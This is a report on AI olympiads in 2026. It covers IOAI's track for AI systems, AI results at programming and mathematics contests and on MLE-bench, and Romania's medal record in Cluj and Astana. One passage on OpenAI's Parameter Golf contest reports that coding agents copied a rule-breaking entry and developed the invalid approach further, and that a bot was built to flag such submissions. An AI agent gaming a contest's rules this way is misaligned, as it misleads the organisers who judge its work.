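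IOAI's rules and FAQ differ on prizes. Under the rules, awards are certificates, and private models are ranked but receive no award. The FAQ lists official medals and an invited talk, with no exception for private models. The FAQ is probably newer, since it gives a later registration deadline (27 July instead of 15 July). IOAI had reserved the right to update the rules before the event.

Under the timetable in the rules, IOAI was due to announce the awards by about 21 September, though the checks described in the FAQ would have taken somewhat longer. IOAI does not seem to have published a ranking, a report or a comparison with the students by early December 2026. It is unclear who took part. Before the contest, IOAI wrote that several major AI labs had expressed interest, and on 5 August The Times of Central Asia described the track as part of that year's programme without naming any entrants.

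### Why the ranking may not settle the comparison

Even if IOAI publishes the ranking, it may not show whether the systems beat the students. In the rules, IOAI promises only each system's percentile among the AI systems, so a system could solve a task almost perfectly and still come last. IOAI also reserved the comparison with students for itself and promised to state it only "in bounded form".

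The points would be misleading as well, because each group has its own scale. Suppose a task has a baseline of 60 per cent accuracy, the best student reaches 85.5 and the best AI system 94. If IOAI scored the students as it did in Beijing, and the committee's own solution did not raise the maximum, the results would be:

| Submission | Accuracy | Points on the students' scale | Points on the AI scale |
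|---|---|---|---|
| Best student | 85.5 | 100 | 75 |
| Another AI system | 90 | 118 | 88 |
| Best AI system | 94 | 133 | 100 |

A fair comparison requires the raw scores, because the official lists would give the best student 100 points and the second AI system 88, even though the system had the better model.

A comparison between contestants and AI systems also needs to account for resources. IOAI ran every submitted program on the same hardware with a single graphics processor, but set no limit on the computers that AI systems used to develop their programs, so a company could have tried hundreds of ideas in parallel. The rules partly address this by asking entrants to declare any use of the internet, multiple agents and private tools, and to publish the cost in dollars and the number of tokens used.

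IOAI has since put the 2026 tasks online, so outsiders can run AI systems on them. These tests will be less reliable than the ones in August because newer models may have been trained on the tasks or their solutions.

### AI results in related contests

AI systems have improved quickly at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world programming contest. In 2025 an OpenAI system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. The system competed in an online track with the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the students.

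In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a ranking from a company that tests AI models, two models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, score 100 per cent on 18 problems from three olympiads, including the one in 2026. The 2026 problems were published after these models were trained, so the models cannot have memorised their answers. Gemini 4 Argon took an average of 24 minutes and $5.31 per problem. At that speed it would finish a contest day of three problems in about 73 minutes.

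Unlike the students, the models could not submit a solution to see its score, so each had to decide when its program was good enough. Neither the models nor the students had internet access.

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, an earlier model, on three IOI tasks with one attempt at each, and found that it had an advantage over the contestants on only one. According to the paper, a comparison based on one or two tasks can make AI look much stronger or weaker than it is. The IOAI² track has six tasks, so it will have some of this problem too.

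A model from the Chinese company RedNote got the first perfect AI score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). A year earlier, the best systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had scored 35 out of 42.

Those contests have right answers. A closer comparison for Cluj is MLE-bench, a test made of 75 past Kaggle competitions in which the AI system has to build a machine-learning model. Its result gets the medal it would have earned on the leaderboard of the human teams. *MLE-World* (2026) lists the thresholds for gold:

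- the top 10 per cent if there were fewer than 100 teams
- the top 10 teams if there were between 100 and 249
- the top 10 plus 0.2 per cent of all teams if there were more

Gold is much rarer in a large Kaggle competition than at an olympiad that gives it to one-twelfth of its contestants. With 2,000 teams, Kaggle would award 14 golds, while the olympiad would award 167 for the same number of contestants. The human teams on Kaggle also include professionals, and they typically have weeks or months to work.

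The agent in *Pro² Agent* (2026), a November paper, won medals in 57 of the 75 competitions, 19 of them gold. It had up to 48 hours for each competition, while contestants in Cluj had an average of 100 minutes per task. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from August, is more useful here because it also reports results over time. Its agent won a medal in 54 competitions, 35 of them within four hours. These figures count the best of three runs, so they slightly overstate how well the agent does in a typical run.

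Medal counts are also a noisy measure. In the *MLE-World* experiments, one competition accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals, and twelve competitions produced none. One method won more golds than another but had a lower average position on the human leaderboards. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on average position.

The bigger problem is that all 75 competitions are old. Winners often publish their solutions, and a language model may have learned from them. The datasets in Cluj were new to everyone. But olympiad tasks are small, and if a program runs in ten minutes, an agent with several processors can test dozens of versions in the time a student needs for a few.

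Nobody has reported running an AI system on the Cluj tasks. Judging by these results, a leading system would probably have won a medal, quite possibly gold. Medals went to the top half of a field of school students, and the winner scored just over half the available points.

### What a medal still measures

AI systems already get full marks on some olympiad tasks. For those tasks, IOAI's statement in the rules of its AI track that "AI models will never overshadow human capabilities" is out of date. A better defence of the medals would not depend on students outperforming AI systems.

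Maxim Panov, another member of IOAI's committee, told MBZUAI that the goal was to test creativity and understanding instead of the ability to train the largest model. If the supervision worked, a medal shows that a student could read an unfamiliar problem, choose a suitable model and find out why it failed, in a few hours and with at most a weak assistant. This is true even if an AI system does the same task faster.

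The more serious objection is that these skills may be worth less. An employer who has an AI agent for building models does not need a person to write a U-Net. Somebody still has to judge the agent's work, according to the usual reply, but this argument is weaker now that AI systems can check code as well as write it. In the radar task, for instance, a person who doesn't understand the metric would accept a network with 99 per cent accuracy that misses a third of the walls and people, but an agent can also calculate how many it misses.

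OpenAI ran a contest that allowed AI agents, and it gives some evidence of what people still contribute. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes the task as training the best possible language model in ten minutes on eight powerful processors, with the model and its training code limited to a total of 16 megabytes. More than 1,000 people took part over eight weeks, and the vast majority mentioned using coding agents.

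The agents made it easier to join and to try speculative ideas. They also produced many small variations on the leading entries. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it and developed the same invalid approach further. On some days the staff received hundreds of submissions, too many to inspect by hand, so OpenAI built a bot to flag suspicious ones.

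OpenAI still found the contest useful for spotting talent, and praised the "taste and persistence" that such challenges can reveal. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and it does not report what the people it noticed went on to do. But the result is plausible, because when everybody has an agent, the differences come from which ideas people pursue and how long they keep at it. Eight weeks is long enough for that to matter, but five hours probably isn't.

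This is a problem for the proposal that olympiads should allow the best AI and set harder tasks. If an AI system working alone gets 95 points out of 100, only five points are left to separate students, and chance alone can change a score by that much. Organisers would have to find tasks on which the system gets perhaps 50 points and a good student with the same system gets 80. They could test tasks by using the AI system's own score as the baseline. But models improve so quickly that a task written in January might be too easy by July. Every student would also need the same expensive system.

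IOAI, by contrast, asks in its call for tasks for 2027 for more theoretical problems that test deep understanding, including pen-and-paper ones. It doesn't mention AI assistants as the reason. Such problems are no harder for AI, as the perfect score in mathematics shows, but students working without a computer are easy to supervise and have to know why a method works. However, a theory paper leaves out most of what makes an AI olympiad different from a mathematics olympiad, such as finding a mistake in the data or deciding what to try next with an hour left.

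Organisers could keep the practical tasks and add a short interview in which students explain their solutions. At ten minutes each, 94 interviews would take almost 16 hours, so a contest the size of the one in Cluj would need several juries and interpreters. Interviewing only students near the top of the ranking would be more realistic.

National selections need to change more than the international finals do. A supervised final can keep AI systems out, but students in Greece had three months to solve machine-learning problems at home, and an AI agent can now do much of that work. Students who rely on one will probably fail a later supervised round, but by then they may have taken places from honest students. A short supervised test should therefore come before places become scarce.

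## The results in Cluj and Astana and what they show about Romania

Roman Mielamud of Ukraine won the Cluj olympiad ahead of 93 other contestants. His teammate Rostyslav Yabchenko also won gold, UOI reported. The same year, Mielamud won silver at the Baltic informatics olympiad in Finland and gold at Ukraine's national one, according to InternetUA.

Ukraine came second in the team ranking, but UOI does not name the team that came first. If teams were ranked by gold medals, the winners must have had at least two. If they were ranked by total score, a team with four good results could have finished ahead of Ukraine, whose other two students won no medals.

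Romania won one gold and seven silver medals, and Burloi, its gold medallist, finished third overall. But according to the olympiad's press release of 20 July, the education ministry decided that the Romanians should take part as a guest delegation, although Romania was the host, and the organisers later adjusted the official ranking.

The organisers gave no reason. The ministry may not have wanted to treat the team as Romania's official one, since it had backed a different national olympiad, ONIA, and the Cluj team came from ROAI. Alternatively, having eight Romanians in a contest for teams of four may have looked unfair.

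Guest status may have benefited the other countries, because half of the official contestants received medals. If the 94 contestants included the eight Romanians, a single ranking would have produced 47 medals, 39 of them for other countries. With the Romanians as guests, the 86 official contestants received 43 medals, and the Romanians still received their eight.

In the same release, the organisers said they were renaming the contest the European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (EUROAI) because of interest from across Europe. Reports from two other countries use that name. North Macedonia won three bronze medals, according to MKD.MK's *Три бронзени медали за Македонија на Европската олимпијада по вештачка интелигенција* (2026). Kazakhstan also won gold, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakh Students Win Gold at European AI Olympiad* (2026).

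| Country | Medals reported from Cluj | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2 gold | UOI |
| Romania (guest) | 1 gold, 7 silver | The olympiad's press release |
| Kazakhstan | At least 1 gold | DKNews.kz |
| North Macedonia | 3 bronze | MKD.MK |
| Slovakia | 1 bronze | RKB |
| Czechia | None | RKB |

### Fourth place in Astana

At the IOAI in Astana two weeks later, all eight Romanians won medals: three gold, two silver and three bronze. *Romania comes in fourth at International Olympiad in AI with 8 medals* (Dumitrescu, 2026) cites Robert Mihai Colca, one of the team's coordinators, for the medals. The gold medallists were David Georgescu, Roland Petrean and Alexandru Thury-Burileanu. Thury-Burileanu finished in the world top 20, according to *Elev român, medalie de aur la Olimpiada de Inteligență Artificială* (Dobran, 2026).

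Two students, Darius-Adrian Dobre and Iulian Nistor, competed in both Cluj and Astana. Dobre won silver each time, while Nistor won silver in Cluj and bronze in Astana. Romania's 16 medals from the two contests therefore went to 14 people.

Reports differ slightly on the size of the Astana field. The Russian team competed against 465 students, according to AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026), a release from the industry body that helped to train it. Adding the eight Russians gives 473, the number of contestants in TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *7 Vietnamese students win medals at International AI Olympiad* (2026) gives 471. The number of countries ranges from 103 in Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) to 108 in reports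 from Romania, Türkiye and Vietnam.

The fourth-place ranking does not seem to be official. DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* (2026) calls the table that put Kazakhstan sixth the "unofficial overall medal standings". None of the reports explains the ranking method, but the medal counts rule out some possibilities. The points in this table are 3 for gold, 2 for silver and 1 for bronze.

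| Country | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Points | Reported place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 1 | AI Alliance |
| Poland | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 3 | Polskie Radio |
| Romania | 3 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 4 | Dumitrescu |
| Kazakhstan | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 6 | DKNews.kz |
| Vietnam | 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 | Not given | Tuoi Tre News |
| Türkiye | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | Not given | TÜBİTAK |

Ranking the countries by gold medals or by points gives the reported order. Gold medals are the more likely method, since most medal tables use them. The total number of medals can't have decided the order, because Russia, Poland, Romania and Kazakhstan all won eight.

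Countries can also be ranked by the average score of their best three students. Unlike a medal table, this method doesn't reward a country for sending more people. By this measure, the Philippines came third behind Russia and Romania at another international AI contest in 2026, which had 224 competitors (Daily Tribune, 2026). The contest in Astana had 473 students from 108 countries, an average of 4.4 per country, so most countries probably sent four or fewer. The Next Web lists Britain, France and South Korea among the countries that Romania beat. Each had four contestants in Beijing to Romania's eight, and if the same was true in Astana, each had half as many chances of a medal as Romania.

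Romania's result was still not luck. If half of the contestants win medals and each has the same chance, the probability that all eight members of a team win one is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. Even with fifty teams of eight, this would happen at about one olympiad in five, but at least four countries did it in Astana.

### The longer record

On the opening day in Cluj, Babeș-Bolyai University said Romania had won 27 medals at the two world olympiads: two gold, ten silver and fifteen bronze. About half of these came from three of the four earlier contests.

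| Contest | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO, Riyadh, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | University of Bucharest (2024) |
| IOAI, Beijing, 2025 | 1 | 4 | 3 | University of Bucharest |
| IAIO, Ljubljana, 2026 | 0 | 1 | 2 | University of Bucharest |
| Remainder | 0 | 4 | 9 | Subtraction |
| Total | 2 | 10 | 15 | Babeș-Bolyai University |

The remaining 13 medals presumably come mostly from the first IOAI, in Burgas in 2024. Polskie Radio describes Poland's results there as places in a team competition, so the university may have counted a team's medal once for each member. It may also have added medals from the team contest in Beijing. Either way, the 27 medals were probably not all individual ones. Romanian students won 14 individual medals at the three contests in the table and eight more in Astana.

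Romania won three golds in Astana, after two in the previous two years combined. It had also won eight medals in Beijing, but only one was gold, which put it seventh in a table sorted by gold. Its move from seventh to fourth therefore depends on two more students winning gold. More golds were also available in Astana, about 40 if IOAI kept the same rule, compared with 24 in Beijing.

Romania often sends the same students to more than one olympiad. Tudor-Ștefan Mușat won silver in Riyadh and gold in Beijing, and Petrean won silver in Beijing and gold in Astana. Tudor Morariu got an honourable mention in Riyadh, then silver in both Beijing and Cluj. A few exceptional students can raise a small country's total for several years, and the total can fall when they leave school.

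### Did Romania succeed without the state?

The Next Web attributes the eight medals in Astana to "talent alone" and stresses how little the state contributed. It says Romania spends well under 1 per cent of GDP on research and development, while the EU average is above 2 per cent. The government also shelved ION, its AI "adviser", and the country may lose a proposed AI factory worth up to €8 billion because investors have no stable government to negotiate with.

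The research figures are rough and undated, but more exact ones would not help the argument much. Research spending pays for laboratories and scientists, and very little of it reaches a 17-year-old learning to train a neural network. The AI factory does not exist yet. These facts are good reasons to worry about Romania's AI industry, but they are weak evidence about who trained the olympiad team.

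The people and institutions that helped are better evidence on that question. The Astana team had support from the education ministry, the union of computer science teachers and the Romanian Hub for Artificial Intelligence, a project led by Politehnica University in Bucharest, according to Bursa's *Romanian students win gold at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Colca is a doctoral student at the West University of Timișoara, and his fellow coordinator Mihai Nan teaches at Politehnica. Both universities are public. The three gold medallists all went to national colleges, which are state schools.

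The Next Web credits dedicated teachers and a well-established olympiad system, which is hard to reconcile with its headline. The state seems to have provided much of that system, though perhaps not much money. Bursa gives no amounts, but Nan's complaint about computing power suggests the budget was tight.

The argument fits the other team better. Nitro, a private association, paid for the trip to Ljubljana, and the backers of the Cluj contest included the trading firm Jane Street and the company Bucharest Cram School. But three public universities, in Cluj, Bucharest and Iași, supported the selection for Cluj, so this team did not rely only on private help either.

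Babeș-Bolyai University explains the results by pointing to its own work. It says that it proposed Romania's first bachelor's degree in AI and helped set the national standards for such degrees, and its rector adds that he promoted AI teaching in schools when he was a minister. A degree programme cannot have taught contestants who were still at school, but it could help indirectly by producing coaches. Colca, for example, is a researcher who coaches, though from another university, and the rector in Timișoara has also claimed some of the credit because of him. Burloi's complaint that he had to teach himself suggests that AI lessons in schools came too late for the 2026 medallists, if they came at all.

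Romania's record in the older olympiads explains more. Two years before his gold in Astana, Petrean won the European junior informatics olympiad with 446.09 points to the runner-up's 443.36 (European Junior Olympiad in Informatics, *Final results*, 2024). In mathematics, Romania's team came second to China, and first among European countries, at the 2026 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (Lupășteanu, *Romania takes top spot at 2026 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO)*, 2026). Neither result can owe much to AI policy. A country that already finds and trains such students only needs to teach them some machine learning to prepare them for an AI olympiad.

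Kazakhstan is a useful comparison because its government was openly involved. Its team prepared for a year with support from two ministries, one of them for AI, and finished two places behind Romania with one fewer gold. The gap is too small to show that ministry support makes no difference, and no one can know how Kazakhstan would have done without it.

The medals also do not measure the strength of a country's AI industry. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive who chairs the AI Alliance's supervisory board, called Russia's victory an indicator of the high level of its national AI. However, Romania finished above the United States in Astana despite having a weaker AI industry.

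### Why the medals say little about ordinary schools

An olympiad team comes from the extreme top of the range of ability, and the top can be excellent where the average is not. Suppose students in country A score 500 on average in a school test, with a standard deviation of 100. In country B the average is 470 and the standard deviation is 130, so its students are weaker on the whole but differ more from one another. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share above 900 is:

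- about 3 in 100,000 in country A
- about 47 in 100,000 in country B

Country B therefore has about 15 times as many potential medallists per head, even though its average student does worse. These numbers are invented, but Romania may well resemble country B. It came fourth in Astana, yet according to The Next Web, the European Commission found a low level of basic digital skills in Romania.

The medallists' schools are further evidence of this. Seven of the 14 students who won medals in Cluj or Astana went to four schools that specialise in informatics and have the word in their names. Such schools also attract students who are already good. Morariu was at a national college in Cluj when he won silver in Beijing. A year later, the list of Cluj medallists gave his school as the International Theoretical High School of Informatics in Bucharest, which Burloi also attended. That school's medallists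 therefore include one whom another school largely taught.

### Where the medallists go next

It is too early to say where Romania's AI medallists will work. The first world olympiads in AI took place in August and September 2024, so a medallist who left school that summer is now in the third year of a degree at most. There seems to be no survey of where they study either.

One of Romania's first AI olympiad medallists has probably become a trainer. Alexandru-Bogdan Miron, from a Cluj high school, won bronze in Riyadh in 2024. He appears to be the Bogdan Miron who helped train the team for Beijing a year later and sat on the international committee in Cluj.

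Mielamud expects to study abroad, most likely on an English-language AI degree at Poznań University of Technology in Poland, and plans to use what he learns to help Ukraine. But his family moved to Kraków after the war began, so his choice is weak evidence of what a Romanian would do. In Russia, HSE University announced that it had admitted IOAI winners. Universities have no reason to publicise medallists who went elsewhere, so a collection of such announcements would make it look as if nearly everyone stayed.

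The Next Web's concern that Romania has trouble keeping its ICT graduates is about tens of thousands of people, not medallists in particular. Medallists may be more likely to leave because foreign universities and employers compete for them, but they also get better offers at home. Nitro and the ministry know who the medallists are and could ask them every year whether they have left Romania.
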